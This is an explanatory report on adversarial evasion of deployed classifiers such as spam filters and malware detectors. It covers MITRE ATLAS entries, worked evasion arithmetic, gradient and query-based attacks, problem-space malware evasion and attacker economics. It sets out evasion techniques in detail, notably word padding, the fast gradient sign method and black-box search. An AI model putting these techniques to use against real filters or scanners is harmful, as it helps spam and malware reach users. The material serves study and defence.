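# Adversarial evasion of deployed classifiers, and its cost in trust and repair

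## What evasion, chaff and integrity erosion are

Adversarial evasion is the practice of changing an input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, while the input still does what its author needs. A classifier, or detector, is a model that assigns an input to a class, such as malicious or benign. Firms use classifiers to filter spam, scan for malware, detect AI-written text and check faces. Most of these classifiers have opponents. Spammers want their mail to reach the inbox, and malware authors want their programs to run. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency NIST's taxonomy of attacks, dates the first demonstrations to 2004, against linear classifiers in spam filters.

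Evasion concerns single errors. A broader claim is that these errors add up, so that people stop trusting the classifier and its owner has to pay to fix or replace it. MITRE, an American non-profit, lists this outcome as a separate attack technique in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It calls the technique "Erode AI Model Integrity", or integrity erosion for short.

### How a deployed classifier works

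A spam filter first turns each message into features, which are numbers or yes/no values that a model can handle. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes features that record whether each word occurs, compare each word's frequency with its frequency in ordinary language, or count short strings of characters. The model combines the features into a score, say between 0 and 1. Mail that scores above a threshold goes to the junk folder, and the rest goes to the inbox. Some systems also have a middle band for uncertain cases. SpamBayes, the filter Barreno and colleagues used to test their attacks, labels some messages "unsure", and Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (web pages that imitate a real site to steal passwords) that sends its uncertain cases to security analysts.

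Before any of this the operator has to train the model. The operator collects messages x with known labels y, where 1 stands for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and the training procedure searches a set of candidate functions Ω for the one that solves

f* = argmin over f in Ω of Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

Here ℓ is the penalty for answering f(x) when the right answer is y, and the sum runs over the training messages. The term ρ(f) measures how complicated the function is, and the weight λ keeps the model from memorising its examples. A low penalty on old mail is only useful if new mail resembles it, which Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. Mail changes on its own over the months, which is called concept drift, and attackers can also break the assumption on purpose. Operators therefore retrain the filter periodically on fresh messages, with labels from analysts or from users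 who press the "report spam" button. This feedback keeps the filter current but also lets outsiders influence what it learns.

Three ratios describe how well the filter does. The counts below are invented and stand for one day's mail.

| | Filter flags | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Legitimate mail | 40 | 7,960 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,940 | 8,060 | 10,000 |

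The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious inputs that the classifier flags, here 1,900 out of 2,000, or 95%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags, 40 out of 8,000, or 0.5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are malicious, 1,900 out of 1,940, or about 98%. The 100 missed spam messages are false negatives, and the 40 wrongly flagged messages are false positives. A lower threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting TPR against FPR. Precision also depends on how much of the incoming mail is spam, so two firms with the same filter can have quite different precision.

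### The spam filter under attack

A spammer evades a filter by editing his messages, without changing the filter itself. He misspells the words that the filter associates with spam, replaces them with rarer synonyms, or adds words that are common in ordinary mail. Barreno and colleagues point out two practical limits: garbling a sales pitch makes it less effective, and the spammer needs some way to see whether the message arrived. Suppose that 500 of the 1,900 spam messages the filter used to catch now get through. TPR drops from 95% to 70%, but FPR stays the same and precision falls only from 97.9% to 97.2%. An analyst who checks only flagged mail would hardly notice, because the missed spam is in users' inboxes and the operator learns of it only when users complain.

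The difficulty of evasion depends on what the attacker knows and what he changes. In a white-box attack, he has full knowledge of the model and can compute which change lowers the score fastest. In a black-box attack, he can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and justify studying white-box attacks because they test a model against the strongest possible opponent. Altering the model's numeric inputs is easy in theory, but a spammer has to send a readable email and a malware author has to ship a program that still runs. Attacks that change the real object are called problem-space attacks, and only these attacks threaten a deployed product.

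Poisoning changes the messages the filter trains on and so produces a different f*, whereas evasion changes a new x and leaves f* as it was. Barreno and colleagues give two examples of poisoning. In the first, a spammer prepares for a campaign by sending harmless messages that contain the same words as the coming spam in a different order. A filter that looks only at single words cannot tell the two apart, and after retraining it lets the campaign through. In the second, the attacker sends spam stuffed with everyday words, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to block normal mail. Both attacks depend on the operator retraining on the attacker's messages at the right moment, which is realistic where a filter trains on everything it receives.

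Chaff is junk input that someone sends to set off many detections or fill a review queue, so that reviewers waste time and miss what matters. The name comes from the metal strips that military aircraft drop to confuse radar. Against the spam filter, the sender would write worthless but harmless messages full of suspicious words. If 2,000 of them arrived and the filter flagged 1,800, TPR would stay at 95% while precision fell to 51%. Unlike evasion, which hides bad inputs among those the filter accepts, chaff buries correct detections among false ones. Barreno and colleagues were doubtful about attacks of this general type. They found few published attempts to overwhelm the learning part of a system without touching its training data, and suspected that someone who wants to cause a denial of service usually has easier means. In their own example, which barely involves the classifier, a spammer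 forges the victim's address as the sender of a campaign, and the bounces, holiday replies and angry answers bury the victim's inbox even if the filter classifies every message correctly.

Unlike these, integrity erosion is an effect on people and budgets, and any of them may lead to it. Missed spam could cause it, as could blocked invoices or a junk folder that nobody has time to check. One successful evasion is not enough, because the term applies only when someone repeatedly causes errors, confidence falls over time, and the owner spends money as a result.

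### The entries in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has separate entries for most of these ideas. The wording and labels below come from its July 2026 data file.

| Entry | Identifier | What it covers | Maturity label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evade AI Model | AML.T0015 | Crafted data or deepfakes that keep a model from identifying content correctly | Realized |
| Erode AI Model Integrity | AML.T0031 | Adversarial inputs that degrade performance in order to erode confidence over time | Realized |
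| Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | AML.T0046 | Junk data that raises the number of detections and wastes analysts' time | Feasible |
| Reputational Harm | AML.T0048.001 | A decline in public perception of, and trust in, an organisation | Demonstrated |

The maturity labels, which date from September 2025, give the level of evidence behind a technique's use, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. The difference between the last two matters particularly for evasion because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, several well-known evasions of commercial malware-detection and email products in ATLAS were researchers'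 demonstrations and led to no attacks in the wild.

The label on Erode AI Model Integrity is based only on evidence that attackers have used the technique. MITRE defines the technique as degrading a model with adversarial inputs to erode confidence in it, and adds that this "can lead to" wasted time and money, both on repairs and on doing by hand the work that the system was meant to automate. The label is not evidence that these losses have occurred or that any firm has lost its customers' trust. An incident in which attackers degraded a model and no customer heard of it could presumably receive the same label. The definition is also unclear about whose confidence is at stake. The only party mentioned is the victim organisation, so the doubters may well be the firm's own staff.

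Trust among outsiders comes under Reputational Harm, which has the weaker label. Even there, MITRE's examples are scandals and false impersonations, neither of which has to involve a classifier failing. Chaff has the weakest label of the four, although MITRE has widened the entry to include floods of minor events and approval requests from AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf and ask a person to confirm certain steps. MITRE also repeats the definitions of *Erode AI Model Integrity* and *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* in D3FEND, its companion catalogue of defences. D3FEND connects attacks with countermeasures through kinds of digital object called artifacts, and neither technique has one attached yet.

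The Realized label on Evade AI Model also needs careful reading, because ATLAS treats the making of adversarial data as a separate technique and labels each method individually. Manual modification, in which the attacker edits an input by trial and error, is Realized. White-box optimisation, black-box optimisation and the transfer of attacks from a substitute model are only Demonstrated. MITRE has evidence that real attackers evade classifiers by hand, but its evidence that the algorithms in the research literature work on realistic systems comes from exercises and demonstrations. The success rates of those algorithms are therefore not estimates of how often criminals succeed.

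### Two meanings of "integrity"

The term "integrity" can be confusing because computer security already used it in a narrower sense. Barreno and colleagues, who published a first version of their taxonomy in 2006 and the full one in 2010, sort attacks along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack only exploits the errors of a finished model. The second is the security violation. An integrity attack lets harmful inputs through as false negatives, while an availability attack makes the system unusable through errors, usually false positives. The third is specificity, which ranges from targeting one chosen message to targeting any message. The axes give eight classes. For example, ordinary evasion by a spammer is an exploratory integrity attack, and poisoning a filter's training data so that it blocks normal mail is a causative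 availability attack.

In ATLAS, by contrast, integrity is roughly the model's overall reliability. Any adversarial input that degrades performance erodes it, whatever kind of error the input causes. Barreno and colleagues would classify an attack that causes many false positives as an availability attack, while MITRE would classify it as eroding integrity.

NIST's taxonomy is closer to that of Barreno and colleagues, but it classifies attacks by what the attacker wanted. In it, Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as interference that forces a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce the predictions the attacker wants. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the service. Evasion falls under integrity, and poisoning can fall under either heading, depending on its aim. An integrity violation therefore need not involve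 false negatives. For example, Barreno and colleagues describe a merchant who tricks a security system into blocking a competitor's customers as intruders. They class the harm from these false positives under availability, but under NIST's wording the attack could equally be an integrity violation, because the system gave the answer the merchant wanted. For attacks on predictive models, NIST's taxonomy has no class for chaff or the loss of confidence.

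This report uses "integrity erosion" as ATLAS defines it. An experiment that reports a successful "integrity attack" in the older sense shows that bad inputs got through, but does not measure confidence in the system or cost.

### The claim and its links

MITRE packs a whole causal story into two sentences. With customers added, it comes apart into four links:

1. Crafted inputs cause a deployed classifier to make errors.
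2. The errors recur, and somebody notices them.
3. Users and customers lose trust in the classifier or its provider.
4. The provider pays for repair and retraining.

The idea that failure drives users away is older than ATLAS. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that users who detect a failure "may lose confidence in the system and abandon it", and added that an undetected failure can carry even greater risks. They considered these consequences plausible but did not test them.

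Evidence for one link does not carry over to the next, for reasons that differ from link to link. Whether an error is discovered depends partly on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to deliver spam or install malware benefits when errors go unseen, since a visible error invites a fix, while one who wants to discredit the filter needs the errors to be seen. The large body of evidence on evasion mostly concerns the first type of attacker, and as the invented counts showed, a filter can lose a quarter of its detections with almost no change in precision.

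Users who notice errors don't necessarily lose trust either. A user who finds spam in the inbox may blame the spammer, have expected some spam anyway, or have no better filter to switch to. Users also see ordinary mistakes every week and usually can't tell which ones an attacker caused. Even when a questionnaire shows a drop in trust, users may not cancel their contracts.

Loss of trust and spending on rep ​air can each occur without the other, despite their order in the list. Engineers can discover an evasion and repair the classifier before any customer hears of it, so the provider spends money although nobody outside has lost trust. Customers can also leave quietly while the provider repairs nothing. Concept drift makes the cost of an attack harder to measure, because an operator who retrains every month would have paid for most of that work without any attacker. Only the additional cost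 is attributable to the attack.

The claim requires every link to hold, so its probability is the product of each link's chance of holding given that the earlier ones did. If each of the four chances were 70%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the claim's probability would be about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A laboratory success rate near 100% would raise only one of those chances, which would bring the claim's probability to no more than about 34%.

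## Theory: why small changes can cross a decision boundary

A linear classifier gives each feature a fixed weight, adds up the weights of the features present in an input, and compares the total with a threshold. Many statistical spam filters have used this method, which is simple enough that a person can work out an evasion by hand. Much the same arithmetic applies to neural networks.

### A linear spam filter, worked through

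Take an invented filter that checks messages for ten words. It computes the score

s(x) = w·x + b

Here x records which words occur (1 if present, 0 if absent) and w holds their weights. The filter blocks any message that scores above zero, so the constant b, called the bias, sets the total weight a message's words must exceed before the filter blocks it.

A spam message contains three suspicious words, with weights 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, which total 4.5. The bias is −2.0, so the score is +2.5 and the filter blocks the message. The spammer then appends seven harmless words with a weight of −0.4 each. These subtract 2.8, so the score falls to −0.3 and the message passes with its sales pitch unchanged.

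A naive Bayes filter, a common type, calculates its weights from word counts. Each weight is the logarithm of the ratio of a word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A word with a weight of −0.4 is about 1.5 times as frequent in legitimate mail as in spam, which is weak evidence. The filter adds the weights of the seven words as if each word were an independent sign of an honest sender, but one person picked all of them for their effect on the total. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam, the seven words lower the filter's estimate of that probability from 92% to 43%.

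The provider might respond by setting the seven weights to zero. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a real proposal to ignore common words, or to move their probabilities to a neutral 0.5, because an attacker can guess them. The table shows how zeroing the weights affects four messages. The pharmacy receipt is legitimate but contains the suspicious words worth 2.0 and 1.0.

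| Message | Suspicious words | Innocuous words | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spam | +4.5 | 0 | +2.5, blocked | +2.5, blocked |
| Padded spam | +4.5 | −2.8 | −0.3, passes | +2.5, blocked |
| Pharmacy receipt | +3.0 | −1.6 | −0.6, passes | +1.0, blocked |
| Note from a colleague | 0 | −1.6 | −3.6, passes | −2.0, passes |

The repair stops the padded spam, but the filter now blocks the receipt as well. Lowering the bias to −3.1 would let the receipt through with a score of −0.1, along with any spam that contains only the same two suspicious words. The filter can no longer use the innocuous words to recognise ordinary mail, even when no spammer is padding messages with them.

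Real filters have the same weakness on a larger scale. For *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on labelled Hotmail messages, using almost 290,000 features. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other a maximum entropy filter, which fits its weights directly to separate the two classes. They rescaled the weights so that adding words whose weights summed to −1 would get the median blocked spam message past the filter. Good words, those with negative weights, averaged about −0.02 in both filters, so about 40 or 45 average ones would be enough.

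When both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. But its better accuracy on ordinary mail did not make it more resistant to attack. Its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so an attacker who found that one feature would be well over halfway to getting a message past the filter. The attacker still had to find the right words, because adding random dictionary words raised a message's spam score in both filters. When the attacker had to guess from public word lists, naive Bayes was somewhat easier to evade.

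### Why many tiny changes add up

The decision boundary of a linear classifier is the set of points where w·x + b = 0. The quickest way to lower the score is to move directly against w, and a step of length t in that direction lowers it by t‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the ordinary (Euclidean) length of the weight vector. The distance from any input to the boundary is therefore

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

In the toy filter, ‖w‖ is about 2.89, so the original spam lies 2.5 / 2.89 ≈ 0.86 from the boundary. The shortest path across would require removing 60% of the heaviest suspicious word and adding 12% of each innocuous one, but the spammer can only add or delete whole words. His seven additions move the email √7 ≈ 2.6, about three times the minimum distance.

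Images allow much finer changes, since a pixel can become slightly brighter or darker. Suppose an attacker may change each feature by at most ε. His best choice is to move every feature by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the score. Each feature then contributes ε times the size of its weight, so the total shift is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

With 1,000 features, a mean weight size of 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the shift is 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 1.0. Each feature contributes only 0.001 on average.

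Random changes of the same size shift the score far less, because about half of them push it the wrong way. If all the weights have size 0.05, random steps of ±0.02 typically shift the score by only about 0.03. The coordinated change shifts it about 32 (√1,000) times as far, and this ratio grows with the number of features. A classifier can therefore tolerate a lot of noise and still fail on a change too small to see.

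Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why models with many inputs are so easy to fool. If the mean weight size is m, the shift is εmn, which grows in proportion to the number of features n while the change to each feature stays the same. This assumes that m stays roughly constant. If the weights shrink as the designer adds features, the shift may not grow at all.

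### From linear filters to neural networks

In a neural network, the effect of a feature depends on the values of the others, so no single weight describes its effect. But at any given input, an attacker can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each feature. For small steps, the gradient plays the same role as w, which is the gradient of a linear classifier, although a neural network's gradient varies from input to input.

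In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues turned this into a general method. They searched the inputs within a distance d_max of the original for the one with the lowest malicious score g(x). Their algorithm repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient and checks the distance. They tested it on malicious-PDF detectors that used counts of keywords in a file's structure as features. Because deleting content tends to corrupt a PDF, they allowed only additions. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, credits this line of work with the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors can be evaded too.

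Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade than support vector machines, a type of classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Biggio and colleagues traced the difference to their attack, which got stuck in flat regions of the network's output, where the gradient is almost zero and gives no direction to follow. The attack began to work once they added a term that drew the search towards areas full of legitimate files.

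Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked on images and asked for the smallest change r that makes a network f assign a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r in its valid range

They called the results adversarial examples, and found one close to every image they tried. Their comparison with noise matches the linear arithmetic. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right when random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable, but it got none right after tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

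Solving that minimisation is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the network's training penalty on input x, given parameters θ and correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ measures how this penalty responds to each input feature, and the sign function keeps only the direction, so every feature moves up or down by exactly ε. To a first approximation, the penalty rises by ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁, which is the linear formula with the gradient in place of w. For logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability, the method finds exactly the most damaging change of that size. For a deep network, it only approximates that change, but it takes little computation because developers already compute gradients to train the network.

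Researchers have disagreed about why the method works on deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare pockets that random sampling would almost never find. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they fill broad regions, because networks behave almost linearly. They measured a network's outputs along the attack direction and found that the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε.

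*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption more directly. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and the paper counts the pieces along a line through the input. An image and its adversarial version usually lay on different pieces, and the attack direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the linear explanation, but it doesn't make the attack weaker, because a function with many small bends can still rise steadily overall.

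### Searching and copying without access to the model

A black-box attacker has to learn about the classifier from test messages. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how many he needs. Their attacker knows which features the classifier uses, has one message that it blocks and one that it accepts, and starts from the message he would ideally like to send. Each change carries a penalty, for example because it weakens the sales pitch. He wants the message that gets through with the lowest total penalty, and he does not need to reconstruct the whole classifier to find it.

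For linear classifiers with continuous features, Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can get as close to the cheapest evasion as he likes with a polynomial number of queries. That means the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, so the search remains feasible as features are added. The proof rests on an algorithm:

1. Turn the blocked message into the accepted one, one feature at a time. At some point the verdict flips, and the last feature changed must have a non-zero weight.
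2. Adjust that feature until the message sits almost exactly on the boundary.
3. From there, measure how far each other feature has to move to flip the verdict, which gives its relative weight.
4. Go back to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

Features that are either present or absent, as in the toy filter, make the attacker's task harder. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can still find an evasion that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. He begins with the accepted message, which differs from his ideal in many words. He then undoes changes, or swaps two for one, until he can do neither without the message being blocked.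 If an evasion with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would need to have more effect than two of his current ones combined, so he could still make a swap.

They also ran the search against their Hotmail filters. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list, and the worst case took nearly 6.5 million. More than half the evasions were within 17% of the minimum cost, and none was more than 50% above it. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, the search failed at the start because swapping words in the message body never changed the verdict. The query counts exclude these runs.

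So secrecy is a limited defence for linear filters, at least in theory. In practice, thousands of test emails to one account might well attract attention, and the proofs rely on the filter staying the same during the search. Lowd and Meek left open how well the method would work against a filter that the operator retrains often. Their result also does not cover every classifier. If a filter accepts only two particular messages and the attacker knows the one that suits his purpose less well, he can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of possibilities.

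An attacker can avoid most of the queries by training a substitute for the target model. He collects examples, labels them with the target's answers where he can, trains the substitute on them, and computes his attack on it. He hopes the attack transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on only 100 PDF files, a fifth the size of the target's training set, and evaded the target almost as often as with full knowledge of it. Their attacker did know the target's features and model type.

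Transfer between dissimilar models is less reliable. Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial digits made for one network on others. Digits made for a network with two layers of 100 units fooled a similar network with layers of 200 units only 6.6% of the time, and the rate in the opposite direction was 20.3%. Larger random noise fooled neither network, so the attacks clearly had something in common, but most failed on the second model.

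Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples transfer between models because models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so shifting an input in a direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in the other. In their test, when a simple linear classifier and a deep network both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. When a model of a very different design and the deep network both erred, they agreed only 54.3% of the time. The researchers concluded that shared linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of transfer but not all of it.

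### From numbers to working objects

So far the attacker has changed a list of numbers. To evade a deployed malware scanner, he needs a program that produces those numbers, and such a program may not exist. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the difficulty of finding one the inverse feature-mapping problem. A scanner's mapping φ turns a program z into a feature vector x = φ(z), but in general no formula turns a modified vector back into a program.

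They set out four constraints that a problem-space attack must satisfy. They developed these for software, but the padded spam from the toy example can illustrate each one.

| Constraint | Meaning | In the spam example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make only certain edits | He can add whole words, but not 12% of a word |
| Preserved semantics | The object still does its job | The reader can still understand the offer |
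| Plausibility | The object looks genuine to a person who inspects it | Seven stray words do not give the message away |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The edits survive clean-up steps before classification | The mail system does not strip the added text |

Meeting these constraints changes the features in ways the attacker did not plan. If he adds a function call to a program, he also has to add the parameters and libraries it needs. Pierazzi and colleagues call these changes side-effect features, written η. The attacker wanted the vector x + δ, but the finished program's vector is x + δ + η. The extra term can make the program look more or less malicious, and for software he usually can't predict which.

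One theorem shows that a working evasion can exist only if a successful numerical attack exists within the domain's limits. A second shows that the converse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change in a real object. Image attacks nearly meet this condition because an attacker can usually set each pixel separately, but software attacks generally do not. A proof that no permitted feature change succeeds would therefore protect a malware detector, but a successful numerical attack does not show that any working program can carry it out.

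This weakens some of the earlier evidence on malware. Pierazzi and colleagues point to an attack that added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. The app still worked, but a simple check for unused permissions could remove the additions. Another attack left traces that tools that don't use machine learning could detect.

Their own attack copied working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, and took a few minutes on average to produce an evasive app. They mainly targeted DREBIN, a linear classifier that records which components an Android app contains, much as the toy filter records words. They also attacked a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, which forces an attacker to change more features. Real software can evidently satisfy the constraints, although the attacker here had full knowledge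 of the model.

### Is evasion unavoidable?

Some theorists have argued that every classifier has adversarial examples, and *Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) calls this safe to assume. In a weak sense it is trivially true, because any classifier that gives different answers over a continuous range of inputs has a decision boundary, and some inputs lie next to it. The more interesting claim is that nearly all realistic inputs lie close to a boundary.

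The best-known argument for that claim comes from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), by Shafahi and colleagues. Its version for inputs on a sphere of radius 1 runs roughly as follows:

1. The inputs lie on the surface of a sphere in n dimensions, where n is large.
2. The inputs of a given class are spread out. Nowhere are they more than V times as dense as they would be if they covered the sphere evenly.
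3. The classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to that class.
4. In high dimensions, almost every point on a sphere is close to any region that covers half of it. The share of points farther away than ε is at most about exp(−nε²/2).
5. So the share of the class's inputs that the classifier gets right, and that have no misclassified point within ε, is at most about V·exp(−nε²/2).

The result depends mostly on the fourth step, which is counterintuitive. On an ordinary globe, many places are far from the southern hemisphere, but in 1,000 dimensions nearly all of the surface lies in a thin band around the equator, so a short step from almost anywhere reaches the other half. Changing the region's shape doesn't help the defender, because a round cap has the fewest points near it of all regions of a given size. This fact is called the isoperimetric inequality, and *Constructing a provably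 adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) uses it to analyze spheres. For an evenly spread class (V = 1) and ε = 0.1, at most 61% of inputs can be safe in 100 dimensions, and at most 0.7% in 1,000.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Gilmer and colleagues, examines how close a typical point is to the errors a classifier already makes. The classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. Suppose it gets a small share μ of the inner sphere wrong. Even if those errors are packed into a single cap, a typical point is only about z/√n away from them, where n is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off a share μ of a normal distribution. An error rate of one in a million gives z ≈ 4.75. In 10,000 dimensions, the nearest error is then about 0.05 away, although two random points on the sphere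 are about 1.41 apart.

The same example shows a limit of the argument. A classifier that measures a point's distance from the centre and puts its boundary at 1.15 makes no errors, and every point is 0.15 away from that boundary. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a near-perfect robust classifier for these spheres by a different method, but notes that Gilmer and colleagues found it extremely hard to train standard networks to be robust on them in high dimensions. Nearby errors in this case result from imperfect learning, since the geometry allows a classifier that makes none.

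A more general objection is that real inputs are not spread out. Photographs make up a minute fraction of all possible grids of pixels, and working programs a minute fraction of all possible files. If a class occupies only a thousandth of the sphere, V is at least 1,000. The limit on safe inputs in the 1,000-dimension example then rises from 0.7% to more than 100%, which rules out nothing. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) similarly argues that if natural examples sit deep inside the region that a network assigns to their class, a theorem about typical points of that region does not explain why they are easy to attack.

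*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Other theorists argue from the design of the network. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) limits its claim to most convolutional networks, a type widely used for images.

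The notion of a small distance is doubtful for spam and malware. A malware author does not care how far his file moves in feature space as long as it still runs, so he may succeed even where every nearby point is classified correctly. A misclassified point nearby is useless to him if no working program corresponds to it. His success depends on whether the edits he can make are enough to cross the boundary.

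The toy filter's innocuous words can subtract at most 2.8 from a message's score, so padding alone can get spam past the filter only if it scores below 2.8. Real filters leave much more room for padding because they score thousands of words. A filter with no negative weights would be immune to padding, but spammers could still misspell the suspicious words, and the filter would go on blocking the pharmacy receipt. Biggio and colleagues expected a similar trade-off from their proposed defence, which draws the boundary more tightly around known legitimate files. An attacker then has to imitate those files more closely, but the operator will probably have to accept more false positives.

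## Economic models: when attacking and repairing pay

An attacker who can get past a classifier still has to decide whether it is worth the trouble. Crafting an evasion costs money, and it earns money only until the provider fixes the classifier. If crafting costs c, the inputs that pass earn r a day, and the fix arrives after T days, the attack makes a profit when

rT > c

Suppose, with invented figures, that crafting messages to evade a filter costs an attacker $2,000 and the messages that pass earn $1,500 a day. The attacker breaks even after 32 hours, so he loses $500 if the provider fixes the filter after one day and makes $2,500 if the fix takes three.

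A more robust filter raises c or lowers r, while a faster repair lowers T. The table compares these changes.

| Provider's situation | Crafting cost | Earnings per day | Days until the fix | Attacker's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter, slow repair | $2,000 | $1,500 | 3 | +$2,500 |
| Crafting costs twice as much | $4,000 | $1,500 | 3 | +$500 |
| Filter stops two-thirds of the crafted messages | $2,000 | $500 | 3 | −$500 |
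| Original filter, fast repair | $2,000 | $1,500 | 1 | −$500 |

The attacker's income is his daily earnings, r, multiplied by T, the number of days from the first message that gets through until the provider repairs the classifier. Cutting T by two-thirds therefore reduces his income as much as blocking two-thirds of his messages. T includes the time the provider takes to notice the attack. If the provider takes a week to notice and a day to repair, an attacker who earns $1,500 a day makes $12,000.

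Fast repair is less effective when an attacker can reuse an evasion. If the same evasion works against ten providers and each fixes it after a day, the attacker earns $15,000 for the same $2,000, and the providers would have to react within about three hours to deny him a profit. If a repair blocks only one version of the message, he may be able to make a new one for $100 and still profit by $1,400 a day, even when the provider blocks each version after a day. To make him spend the $2,000 again, the provider has to remove the underlying weakness.

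For the provider, a repair pays only if it prevents losses greater than its cost. If missed spam costs the provider $300 a day and a repair costs $3,000, the repair is worthwhile only if the attack would otherwise last more than ten days. So an attacker can make a good profit from a weakness that is not worth repairing, at least until other attackers find it.

### Three models of the contest

A provider who expects evasion can also choose a filter with the attacker's response in mind. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) works this out for spam filters. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) also studies spam, but as a Stackelberg game, in which the provider commits to a filter first and the attacker responds after seeing it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) extends the idea to people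 who adjust their own data, such as school applicants.

| Model | Who moves when | What each side knows |
|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | The provider trains an ordinary filter, the attacker adapts to it, and the provider answers with a filter that expects the adaptation | Each side knows the other's costs and gains, but the attacker believes that the provider does not expect him |
| Brückner and Scheffer | The provider commits to a filter, then senders change their mail | Senders see the filter, and the provider knows what they want and what changes cost them |
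| Hardt and colleagues | The provider publishes a classifier, then people change their inputs | People see the classifier, both sides know the cost of changes, and the provider may have only labelled examples to learn from |

The attacker in the 2004 model looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets a blocked message through, and makes them only if they cost less than he gains. The provider then runs his calculation backwards. When a message x′ arrives, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages x that the attacker would have turned into x′:

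P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x with A(x) = x′

Here A(x) is the attacker's altered version of x. In the previous section's toy filter, a message with three suspicious words and seven innocuous ones passed. Under this rule the same combination is suspicious, because it is what a spammer would make from the original spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages, and all 481 once the attacker could add up to 20 words to each. The filter designed to account for the attacker missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the attacker replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one 164.

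These results assume that the attacker knows the original filter perfectly but doesn't know that the provider has replaced it. Lowd and Meek called such perfect knowledge unrealistic. Dalvi and colleagues accepted that real opponents would not know each other's costs exactly, but thought that both could estimate them roughly.

They also ran the game for many rounds, and it never reached a stable state. The attacker added words that the filter counted as evidence of legitimate mail, so those words became common in spam and the filter stopped counting them. When the attacker switched to other words, the filter began counting the first set again, and the attacker could reuse it. The provider's results swung between two levels. The simulated provider retrained automatically, but the paper describes the practice of its day as repeated manual rebuilding, at much human effort and cost. This supports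 the idea that attackers cause recurring repair costs, although the paper gives no figure for them.

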